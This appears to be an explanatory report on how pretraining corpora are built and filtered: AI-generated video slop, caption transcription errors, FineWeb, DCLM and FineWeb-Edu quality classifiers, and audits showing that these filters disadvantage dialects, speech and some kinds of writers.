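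Other recognisers have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a 2026 paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each invented text for 25.2% of noise files that should have produced none. The paper's own system reduced the rate to 4.5%. Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can, however, remove real sentences from a corpus along with invented ones. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained on non-speech audio produced words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's room-tone clips, but it recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

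### How many such videos there are

Two small samples come from Kapwing, which makes video-editing software. For the *AI Slop Report*, staff opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and watched the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. They judged 104 of them (21%) to be AI-generated and 165 (33%) to be "brainrot", meaning compulsive nonsense that is often made with AI. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, staff did the same on TikTok in May 2026 and counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop.

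Each figure comes from one account, as Search Engine Journal notes of the TikTok test, and Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject. A feed also shows what the platform recommends, which may differ a lot from what people upload. Kapwing's larger TikTok sample, of 10,742 videos under popular tags, allows a better comparison between subjects. Staff labelled as slop 35.0% of the science and education videos, 33.8% of the health videos and 33.5% of the history videos, but only 1.6% of the fitness videos. Science, health and history are subjects that a corpus builder would particularly want. Kapwing did not report AI as a category, so the sample does not show how many of the videos speculate about it.

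For a text corpus, the number of words matters more than the number of videos. India's Bandar Apna Dost, the slop channel with the most views in Kapwing's YouTube study, mainly shows a realistic monkey in human situations. Its 500 or so videos may contain very little speech. A three-hour history narration contains as many words as 180 one-minute videos of non-stop talking. Kapwing's feed samples didn't cover long narrations.

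### What YouTube removes

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority for 2026. In his annual letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), he promised to build on existing systems against spam, clickbait and repetitive content. YouTube is targeting low-quality videos, whether people or AI made them. Mohan has said that being 75% AI-generated doesn't make a video better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated.

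Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to Net Influencer. The 16 channels had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

A much larger number comes from Google researchers. The abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system at "a major Online Video Platform" terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters over six months. The full text, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, omits the number of channels and describes the system as designed for such platforms, without naming YouTube. 凤凰网's *先生成后治理* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* article, identifies the platform as YouTube and quotes YouTube's reply that the research does not reflect all the safeguards it uses when enforcing its policies. Fstoppers'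 *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* advises readers to treat the paper as published research rather than a confirmed account of YouTube's live system.

The system first uses technical traces and the timing of activity to group accounts that one person or script seems to control. It then uses transcripts, titles, pictures and the pace of uploads to check whether the channels in a group publish similar synthetic material. A language model classifies each channel, and people review the unclear cases. On synthetic text-to-speech stories, the automatic removals had 95% precision and 83% recall. Users got fewer than 1% of decisions overturned on appeal, but as Fstoppers points out, that figure leaves out anyone who never appealed or who appealed and lost.

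These removals help a corpus builder less than you would expect from the total. The system mainly targets coordinated groups, so a lone operator with one channel of invented medieval cures may well escape. Nobody has published how many slop channels remain, so the share that Google caught is unknown. Removal also doesn't affect captions that somebody has already downloaded. A corpus builder who wanted to copy the method could search the transcripts for scripts that share a template, but would lack Google's private evidence about who controls which accounts.

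### Choosing channels by hand

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues wanted only text that anyone may legally reuse. YouTube lets uploaders mark a video as CC BY, a licence that allows reuse with credit, but the label isn't always valid. Someone may copy a television programme, upload it and mark it CC BY, although only the programme's owner can grant that licence. Kandpal and colleagues call this license laundering, and they considered it so common on YouTube that they left out YouTube-Commons altogether.

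Instead they picked over 2,000 channels by hand, choosing ones that consistently publish original, openly licensed videos with speech. The selection includes lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays and vlogs. Choosing by hand was feasible because each channel covered about 550 videos on average.

Li and colleagues searched YouTube for keywords from Wikipedia, kept videos with an open licence, and then looked through the rest of each video's channel. This method finds far more languages and subjects, but a slop channel can get in by choosing the right licence. That wouldn't be licence laundering, since a licence covers who may copy a video, regardless of its quality.

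Even a channel that someone has approved by hand can later change owners or switch to machine-written scripts, as some of the websites in He and Govindan's study did. Kandpal and colleagues gathered their data in late 2024, so anyone who extends the collection would need to check the channels again.

No study isolates what low-quality transcripts do to a pretrained language model. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on individual sources and gave more weight to the sources that produced better ones, but they compared whole sources, such as patents and research papers. In their caption experiment, Li and colleagues did separate better text from worse, but they trained speech recognisers. A direct test would transcribe the same videos twice, once carelessly and once with corrections, and train two otherwise identical language models, one on each set of transcripts. Testing the effect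 of slop scripts would require varying the videos while keeping the transcription quality the same.

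## How quality filters score a document

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so corpus builders use software to decide which ones are good enough. They use hand-written rules, measures of how predictable the text is, and classifiers that compare each page with a chosen set of good documents. None of these methods checks whether a page's claims are true. Most pipelines apply the rules first because they take little compute.

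### Hand-written rules

A rule measures something simple about a page and removes the page if the number crosses a threshold. The rules for C4, an early web corpus, removed pages that contained a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or "lorem ipsum" (the dummy Latin that designers use as filler). They also deleted every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested C4's rules in *The FineWeb Datasets* and found that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the text. They left it out of FineWeb and looked for rules that removed less text.

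To find them, they computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse collection of pages. The better collection was a 2013 snapshot of Common Crawl without its internal copies. The worse one was what remained of that snapshot after they had also removed every page that recurred in later snapshots. The remainder had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because decent pages tend to stay online and turn up in later crawls too. Wherever a statistic differed clearly between the two collections, the researchers set a threshold. They got 16 candidate rules, trained small models to test them, and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if

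- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removed 10.1% of the text),
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines (12.5%), or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%).

Together these rules removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The developer first trains a small reference model, often on Wikipedia and books. For each token in a document, this model gives a probability based on the tokens before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_N,

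perplexity = [p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁)]^(−1/N)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The usual filter keeps the documents with the lowest perplexity. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a variant that drops the documents furthest from the median in either direction, so it also removes text that is unusually easy to predict.

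Perplexity filters favor predictable text, which isn't always good. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* that these filters often kept questions without answers and pages that repeated common phrases. The filters also rejected some well-written pages on unusual subjects, including a detailed text about an art installation in Manchester.

Perplexity also takes a lot of computation. Seo and colleagues needed 216 GPU hours to filter a corpus of 6 billion tokens with it. Their faster method uses only how common each token is in the corpus. Words like "the" and "is" make up a fairly steady share of normal English, so a document with an odd mix of common and rare tokens is probably not normal prose. The filter calculates the average and spread of these frequencies for each document and discards the outliers, which included pages of line breaks, foreign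 text and bare lists of nouns. This took a quarter of an hour, and the resulting models did better on average across 20 benchmarks than models trained on perplexity-filtered text. If removing such outliers is enough to match a perplexity filter, perplexity filtering may help mostly by removing gibberish.

### Scoring by resemblance

To train a quality classifier, a developer needs a set of good examples and a random sample of ordinary crawl text. The classifier learns which features distinguish them, then gives each page a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the page came from the good set. With equal numbers of examples on each side, a perfect classifier would give page x the score

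s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of such a text in the good set and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. A page that is nine times as likely in the good set scores 0.9.

The developer then chooses what fraction k of the pages to keep, and the filter keeps those with the highest scores. If s(x) is the score of page x and C(t) is the share of crawl pages that score t or lower, the filter keeps x when C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k. With k at 10%, a page must outscore about 90% of the crawl.

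This rule keeps the same share of any crawl, regardless of the crawl's quality. If content farms publish many more pages that score well, those pages can displace others that would have passed a few years earlier.

### DCLM

Much of current practice goes back to two public recipes from 2024. One is DCLM, a project by researchers at universities and companies. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The researchers started from 200 billion Common Crawl documents, all from before 2023. They applied the rules from RefinedWeb, removed duplicates, and filtered the rest with fastText, a very fast classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

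1. They collected 200,000 good examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its top-rated answer, and the thread needed at least three comments and a best answer with a score of 5 or more.
2. They drew 200,000 random pages from their own reproduction of RefinedWeb as examples of ordinary crawl text.
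3. They scored every page and kept the top 10%, which left 3.8 trillion tokens.

The researchers tested each choice by training identical models on differently filtered text. Their main measure, Core, averages 22 tests on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects where random guessing scores 25%. For models with 7 billion parameters, the classifier raised Core from 38.3 to 41.0 and MMLU from 25.4% to 29.2%. With better training settings, it raised Core from 39.7 to 44.1 and MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3%.

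The choice of good examples mattered a lot, as these results with the original settings show.

| Good examples | Share kept | Core | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
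| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The last three rows all have Core scores below 38.3, the score without a classifier. Choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia seems to have made the model worse on these tests, even though Wikipedia is good text by most standards.

Li, Fang and colleagues also compared fastText with other methods, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Core was 27.5 without a filter, 29.0 with a perplexity filter and 30.2 with fastText. Asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training gave 28.6. Sachdeva and colleagues, who developed that method, found that it consistently beat perplexity filtering, but they trained a different type of model on C4. Keeping the fifth of pages with the highest PageRank gave 26.1, worse than no filter, even though well-linked domains contain less machine-written text.

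### FineWeb-Edu

The other method uses a large language model's ratings instead of a set of good examples. Penedo and colleagues used it to extract educational pages from FineWeb.

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, rated 460,000 pages from a 2024 snapshot for educational quality. It used a scale from 0 to 5 and built up each score criterion by criterion. The prompt told it to focus on knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level, to stop it from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.
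2. The researchers trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of these ratings. An embedding model turns the page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula turns those numbers into a score.
3. They tested it on the other 50,000 pages. For telling pages rated 3 or higher from the rest, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%.
4. They scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU hours, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. These contained 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

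The 82% measures agreement with Llama, so it doesn't show how often a teacher would agree. The threshold also strongly affects the size of the corpus. With a minimum score of 2, the filter keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Filtering raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. They chose 3 as the threshold for the best balance between knowledge tests and others such as HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday scene continues. The filtered model was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and worse at predicting text from Reddit and Twitter.

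Li, Fang and colleagues found that DCLM-Baseline produced a stronger model than FineWeb-Edu. After training on 280 billion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for German. Text selected by a filter trained on translated DCLM examples produced a better model than the unfiltered corpus did, but text selected by a filter trained on FineWeb-Edu's data did not.

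### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3's developers repeated high-scoring pages, and some developers now use more than one score. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, DataMan, to rate documents on 14 quality criteria and sort them into 15 subject domains, so a developer can choose good text within each domain.

Other researchers have adapted these methods to more languages. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi built DCLM-style filters for 20 languages. Models trained on the filtered data matched the MMLU score of models trained on the unfiltered corpus, with as little as 15% of the training tokens. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares multilingual classifiers with one trained on a single language.

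*TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained classifier. It groups documents by similarity into a tree of clusters, and a large language model rates a sample from each cluster. The filter keeps a cluster if nearly all of its sample is good, discards it if nearly all of the sample is bad, and otherwise splits it into smaller clusters and repeats the process. Gemma 3 models trained on the result beat models trained on a random sample across eight benchmarks. They also beat models trained with a FineWeb-Edu-style filter, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as raters. Rating only samples saves a great deal of computing, but the filter can discard a good page without rating it because nearly all the sampled pages from its cluster were bad.

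### What the classifier selects

The usual explanation for these classifiers' success is that they find web pages similar to the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apple in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a large web corpus, using several good sets and several filtering strengths. They then trained a model with 350 million parameters on each filtered version and measured its accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and how well it predicted text from the good set.

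As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally improved. Prediction of the good set improved at first and then got worse, for every good set except ARC-Easy itself. If the usual explanation were right, both should have kept improving. With two of the good sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus did.

The score depends on the ratio of p_good to p_crawl, so a page ranks highly if it is common in the good set and rare in the crawl. Suppose clear everyday prose makes up 8% of the good set and 4% of the crawl, while worked science problems make up 2% and 0.1%. The prose is four times as common as the science problems in the good set, but it scores 0.67 and they score 0.95. A strict filter keeps the science problems and discards the prose. A model trained on the filtered data then gets worse at predicting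 everyday prose, even though prose is the larger part of the good set.

To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues scored the documents in one good set with its own classifier and divided them into ten equal groups. As they made the web filter stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top groups were also more similar to ARC-Easy. In effect, the classifier had filtered the good set too, and the documents it scored highest happened to be useful for the test.

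One surprising consequence is that a model can do better when trained on the pages a classifier selects than on the good examples used to train that classifier. The researchers used one classifier to select the top 20% of the crawl, which gave them a new set of good examples large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set got 50.1% on the benchmark. They then used the same set as the good examples for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier got 53.8%. A developer with unlimited good text might therefore still do better with filtered web pages.

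They also tested whether the scores measure quality in general. They argue that training on truly cleaner text should also help a model predict dirtier text. This mostly held when they made dirty text by shuffling the words of some documents, but training on text that the classifier rated higher did not help in the same way with text that it rated lower. They conclude that the score mostly reflects style or subject matter, and that filtering by it improves a model by making the training text more like common benchmarks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier reported a result consistent with this. Its classifier rated academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, but filtering with it helped most on questions about those fields.

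Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters mainly to remove bad text, not to find a small perfect subset. Their results only partly support this, because accuracy mostly kept rising as the filters got stricter. DCLM's models also did better when the filter kept 10% rather than 20%. Nearly all the experiments used small models and a school science test, so a stricter or looser filter might work better for larger models and other tests.

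The scores in DCLM's corpus suggest that the filter mostly removes bad text. Zyphra, an AI developer, found pages in the corpus that scored only about 0.04. By the formula above, text with that score is 24 times as common in the crawl as in the good set. Those pages were still in the top 10%, so most of the crawl scores even lower, and many of the pages DCLM keeps don't look much like its good examples.

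### Four texts about AI

Here are four invented texts, with slashes for line breaks. Real filters would reject them all as too short, so each one stands for a longer page in the same style.

- **An explainer:** "Artificial intelligence is a technology that allows computers to learn from data. It is important to understand AI because it is changing every part of our lives. Soon AI will think for itself and solve humanity's greatest challenges."
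- **A forum post:** "re: chatbots lying on purpose / nah, reran that eval w/ 3 seeds / temp 0 vs 1, same prompts / 31% lies drops to 4% once u fix the grader / regex was counting refusals lol / logs in my repo"
- **A keyword page:** "AI robot price / AI robot near me / AI robot price / AI robot near me / best AI robot 2026"
- **A research note:** "We asked five chatbots 200 questions about tax law and found that 38% of the answers were wrong. Most errors involved rules that had changed within the past year."

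The forum post is the most useful text about chatbot deception. Its writer repeated an experiment, found that most of the supposed lies came from a scoring mistake, and says where to find the evidence. The explainer contains a basic definition, a platitude and an unsupported prediction.

FineWeb's three rules can be applied exactly. The explainer and the research note pass. The keyword page fails all three. Half of the forum post's lines are under 30 characters, which is acceptable, but the post fails because none of its lines end in punctuation.

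The perplexities below are invented, and the filter keeps any document that scores under 50. A model trained on Wikipedia and books predicts stock phrases and repetition well but slang and abbreviations poorly.

Suppose the classifier multiplies the odds that a text came from the good set by a fixed factor for each of a few words and phrases. The factor is 4 for "learn from", 3 for "is important" and "found that", 1/4 for "nah", 1/5 for "lol", and 1/20 for "near me". The explainer's odds are 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, so its score is 12/13, or 0.92. The forum post's odds are 1 to 20, so its score is 1/21, or 0.05. The educational scores are guesses at what a rater looking for school-level material would give.

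| Text | FineWeb's rules | Perplexity | Classifier score | Educational score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explainer | Pass | 10 | 0.92 | 3 |
| Forum post | Fail | 150 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Keyword page | Fail | 6 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Research note | Pass | 30 | 0.75 | 2 |

The explainer passes every test. It is the only text left if the classifier keeps the top quarter, and the only one with an educational score of at least 3. The forum post fails every test, and the perplexity filter would rank the keyword page above it.

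The example shows how this ranking can arise, but most of its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens. DCLM's real classifier might give the forum post a higher score, because half of its good examples came from Reddit. But those examples were popular answers to beginners' questions, which are quite different from a terse reply between specialists. The rules would also probably remove the post before the classifier could score it.

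Real filters let empty text through. Zyphra found about a million near-copies of a template for rating website safety in DCLM's corpus. The template has questions about whether the site is a scam and blank spaces for votes. One copy scored 0.48, perhaps because the template is full of questions, like DCLM's examples of good text.

### Do quality scores favour machine-written text?

DCLM's good examples include answers written by a language model, which come from OpenHermes 2.5. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models, describes OpenHermes 2.5 on its website as a million entries of "primarily GPT-4 generated data". *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes DCLM's good examples as model-generated, but that leaves out the half from Reddit.

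The classifier's crawl examples date from before 2023, so almost all the GPT-4 writing it saw was labeled as good text. A phrase that is common in GPT-4's writing but was rare on the older web would have a very high ratio of p_good to p_crawl, so it should raise a page's score. This probably did little harm to DCLM's own corpus, which also predates ChatGPT, but it could matter much more when a developer runs the same classifier on a crawl from 2026. These conclusions are inferred from the recipe rather than measured.

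In the experiments logged in *Quality Classifier Comparison*, adding more ELI5 examples helped more than adding more from OpenHermes 2.5, which suggests that the model-written half might not be essential.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) made the closest measurement in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

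| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or lower to at least 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Average scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose in all 26 subject areas tested. An extra 6% is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text in FineWeb. A content farm that uses a language model to rewrite other people's pages could get some of the rewritten versions into a corpus whose filter would have rejected the originals.

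The experiment changed both the style and the author, so it can't show which raised the scores. A person who rewrote the same pages like an encyclopedia might raise the scores just as much, and a model that rewrote them as forum posts might lower them. Some rewritten pages could also be real improvements, for instance if the model tidied a messy layout.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also studied where the classifier's preferences come from by having three master's students rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. These documents' scores had changed the most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. Still, it suggests that some of the small classifier's tendency to give high scores comes from the large model that labelled its training data.

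In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two other Llama models rated summaries from 1 to 5 and scored the human-written ones 1.06 and 0.57 points below the average for model-written ones. This is only weak evidence about FineWeb-Edu, because summaries are not web pages and the model-written ones may have been better.

A preference like this can depend heavily on the training examples. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied search models, which rank passages by their relevance to a question. One of them, Contriever, strongly preferred human-written passages after training on human text, scoring +96.4 on a measure where positive numbers mean a preference for human writing. It scored −49.7 after training on a machine-written version of the same collection. If quality classifiers behave similarly, a developer could reduce the preference by adding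 machine-written pages to the examples of ordinary crawl text, so that GPT-4's style no longer distinguishes the two sets of training examples.

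## Which writers and speakers quality filters discard

A quality classifier can learn the style of the human writers in its good examples, just as it can learn GPT-4's style. If most of those examples come from one kind of person writing about a few subjects, the classifier tends to score other people's writing lower, even when it is good.

### How the bias arises

The classifier can't distinguish what makes its good examples good from whatever else they have in common. If those examples contain a lot about politics and little about cooking, a clumsy page about an election has a large scoring advantage over a carefully written recipe.

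The good examples also come from particular people. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to as its good examples. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of the domains in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

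Some biases come from the software. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) points out that fastText, the program behind DCLM's classifier, adds an invisible end marker to each training document and learns a weight for it as if it were a word. The marker is one of ten items in a nine-word comment, but one of a thousand in a 999-word article. If the classifier associates the marker with bad examples, it lowers the scores of short texts the most. Nait Saada and colleagues also found a classifier that used length itself as a stand-in for quality, because its good examples were shorter than the crawl pages.

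### Audits of older filters

The best-known audits cover filters that predate DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched each school's location with census data and found higher scores in areas with more expensive homes and more graduates, and lower scores in rural areas. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and doubling local home values added one point. These effects are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

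Subject matter had a larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The filter's scores also matched other notions of quality poorly. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the question being answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction.

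In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to find out who ran the site, and tested ten filters on another page from the same site. The table shows results for four classifiers trained on different examples of good text. If subject made no difference, every figure would be 10%.

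| Good examples | Subject with most pages in the top tenth | Subject with most pages in the bottom tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | University research (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |

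The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages put 43% of game developers' pages and 35% of data scientists' pages in the top tenth of scores, and 31% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages scored better than organisations' pages, and with nearly every filter this held when they compared pages on the same subject. They had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores, but filters that check whether a page is in English often removed pages from Asia. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many foreign names.

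Blocklists can discard writers too, because a single listed word is enough to remove a page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the list of "bad" words used to filter C4. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual, and the rest included pages on medicine and law. The researchers also used software that guesses a text's dialect from its words, and found that the list removed 42% of documents labelled African American English and 32% labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% labelled white-aligned English. They recommend against using blocklists on web data.

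### Audits of current filters

DCLM's classifier may have reversed the older preference for news. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier in the same way and read the documents with the most extreme scores. They suspect the classifier learned to treat news articles as low quality because its good examples were questions with answers and its bad examples were ordinary web pages, including news. But *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which used a different classifier, found that news and explanatory articles had the largest share of high-quality text. Different developers' filters could therefore score the same news story very differently.

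In *Data Caricatures*, the most thorough recent audit of how filters treat dialect, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters, including DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. They used 235,490 web texts that software had labelled African American Language and an equal number labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their examples of good text, so using formal writing as the reference doesn't always produce this bias.

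By their counts, African American Language made up 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter cut the dialect's share about thirtyfold.

But the labels behind these numbers are poor. Deas and colleagues had three speakers of the dialect read a sample of the labelled texts from C4. Where the software was at least 90% confident, the readers found features of the dialect in only 23% of texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts that did have such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to be by a human. A good filter should remove lists of search terms, so some of the thirtyfold cut is probably justified, as is some of the 42% in the older C4 audit, which used the same labelling software.

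In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sample leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these figures don't show how often the list removes mentions of either group overall. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be lower.

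Quality classifiers don't reliably remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes one that used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. It kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of those that other filters flagged as harmful.

### Why speech scores badly

People who speak without a script repeat themselves, use fillers and abandon sentences halfway. Suppose a researcher says this in an interview: "yeah so i mean the the model it passed um but only when you told it what the test was". The point is clear, and it could be an important one. But a transcript in this form would probably fail most of the filters:

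- C4's rules delete any line that doesn't end in punctuation, and FineWeb's drop a page if almost none of its lines do.
- A model trained on Wikipedia can't easily predict "the the" or "passed um", so the text has high perplexity.
- A classifier based on pairs of words has seen few such pairs in its edited good examples.
- The speaker says "I" and "you", which lowered the scores of the school opinion pieces.

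Some of these problems come from the transcript rather than the speaker. *OLMoASR* (2025), which describes a set of open speech recognisers, notes that many machine-made transcripts are almost entirely in capitals or in lower case, or repeat whole lines. Removing such transcripts produced better recognisers. But a language model could still learn from a good lecture in lower case, so a corpus builder might do better to transcribe it again than to discard it. A new transcript wouldn't fix broken sentences, though.

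A synthetic history video has fewer of these problems because its narrator reads finished prose. A quality filter would therefore probably score its transcript higher than one of a historian talking without notes, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The closest test is another experiment by Deas and colleagues, who ran their 16 filters on hip hop lyrics, tweets and transcribed conversations between African American speakers. Eleven filters scored the conversations highest. Filters therefore don't always rank natural speech last, but lyrics and tweets are easy to outscore, and the tweets were only a third as long on average. The experiment included neither edited prose nor transcripts of white speakers, so it can't separate the effect of speech from that of dialect. A better test would compare filters' scores for verbatim interview transcripts with their scores for edited versions of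 the same interviews.

A developer might reply that models learn little from transcripts anyway. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on a single register (a kind of language suited to a particular situation). Instructions and descriptions gave the best average results on nine benchmarks, and opinion writing came fourth. Spoken text (mostly interviews and speeches), forum discussion and news did noticeably worse. Adding speech or discussion to a mixture of the better registers also lowered the average.

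These results don't show whether speech is worth keeping. The benchmarks test things like science knowledge and sentence completion, and Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that this choice disadvantages some registers. None of the tests measures how well a model follows a rambling question. The model trained on the unfiltered mixture also beat every model trained on a single register, so a register that does poorly alone may still be useful in a mixture.

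### Which writing about AI is likely to survive

No audit has compared writing about AI by author or register before and after filtering, so the results above support only guesses about which writers and speakers the filters discard.

Encyclopedic explainers probably score highest, because they resemble Wikipedia, school material and answers to beginners' questions. Long company posts that explain a product's technology should score well for the same reason. Product pages probably score much lower, since Lucy and colleagues found that short, repetitive pages lowered organisations' scores. Software engineers who write about AI on their own sites may have an advantage over, say, estate agents who describe how chatbots are changing their work.

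Filters are more likely to discard forum debate, because arguments between specialists don't much resemble the popular answers that DCLM took from Reddit. Interviews have the same problems as other speech, and people in them usually talk in the first person.

How much fiction is kept depends heavily on the filter. The good examples for GPT-3's filter included thousands of novels, so a story about a rogue AI could score well. A rater looking for school-level teaching material would probably give the same story a low score. Two developers could therefore train on very different amounts of fiction about hostile machines, even if neither mentions AI in their filtering rules.

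If these guesses are right, filtering leaves a corpus with more confident exposition about AI and less disagreement, but not necessarily less speculation.

A researcher could check this with fairly little work. Wettig and colleagues have published software that labels pages by topic and format. The researcher could pick out the pages about AI in a crawl sample, label them, and compare the mix of labels before and after each filter.

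### Better benchmarks and possible remedies

The strongest argument for quality filters is that they improve model performance. In experiments by Wettig and colleagues with 1-billion-parameter models, FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%, and DCLM's raised it to 55.1%. A developer who loosens the filter to keep more kinds of writing might get a less capable model.

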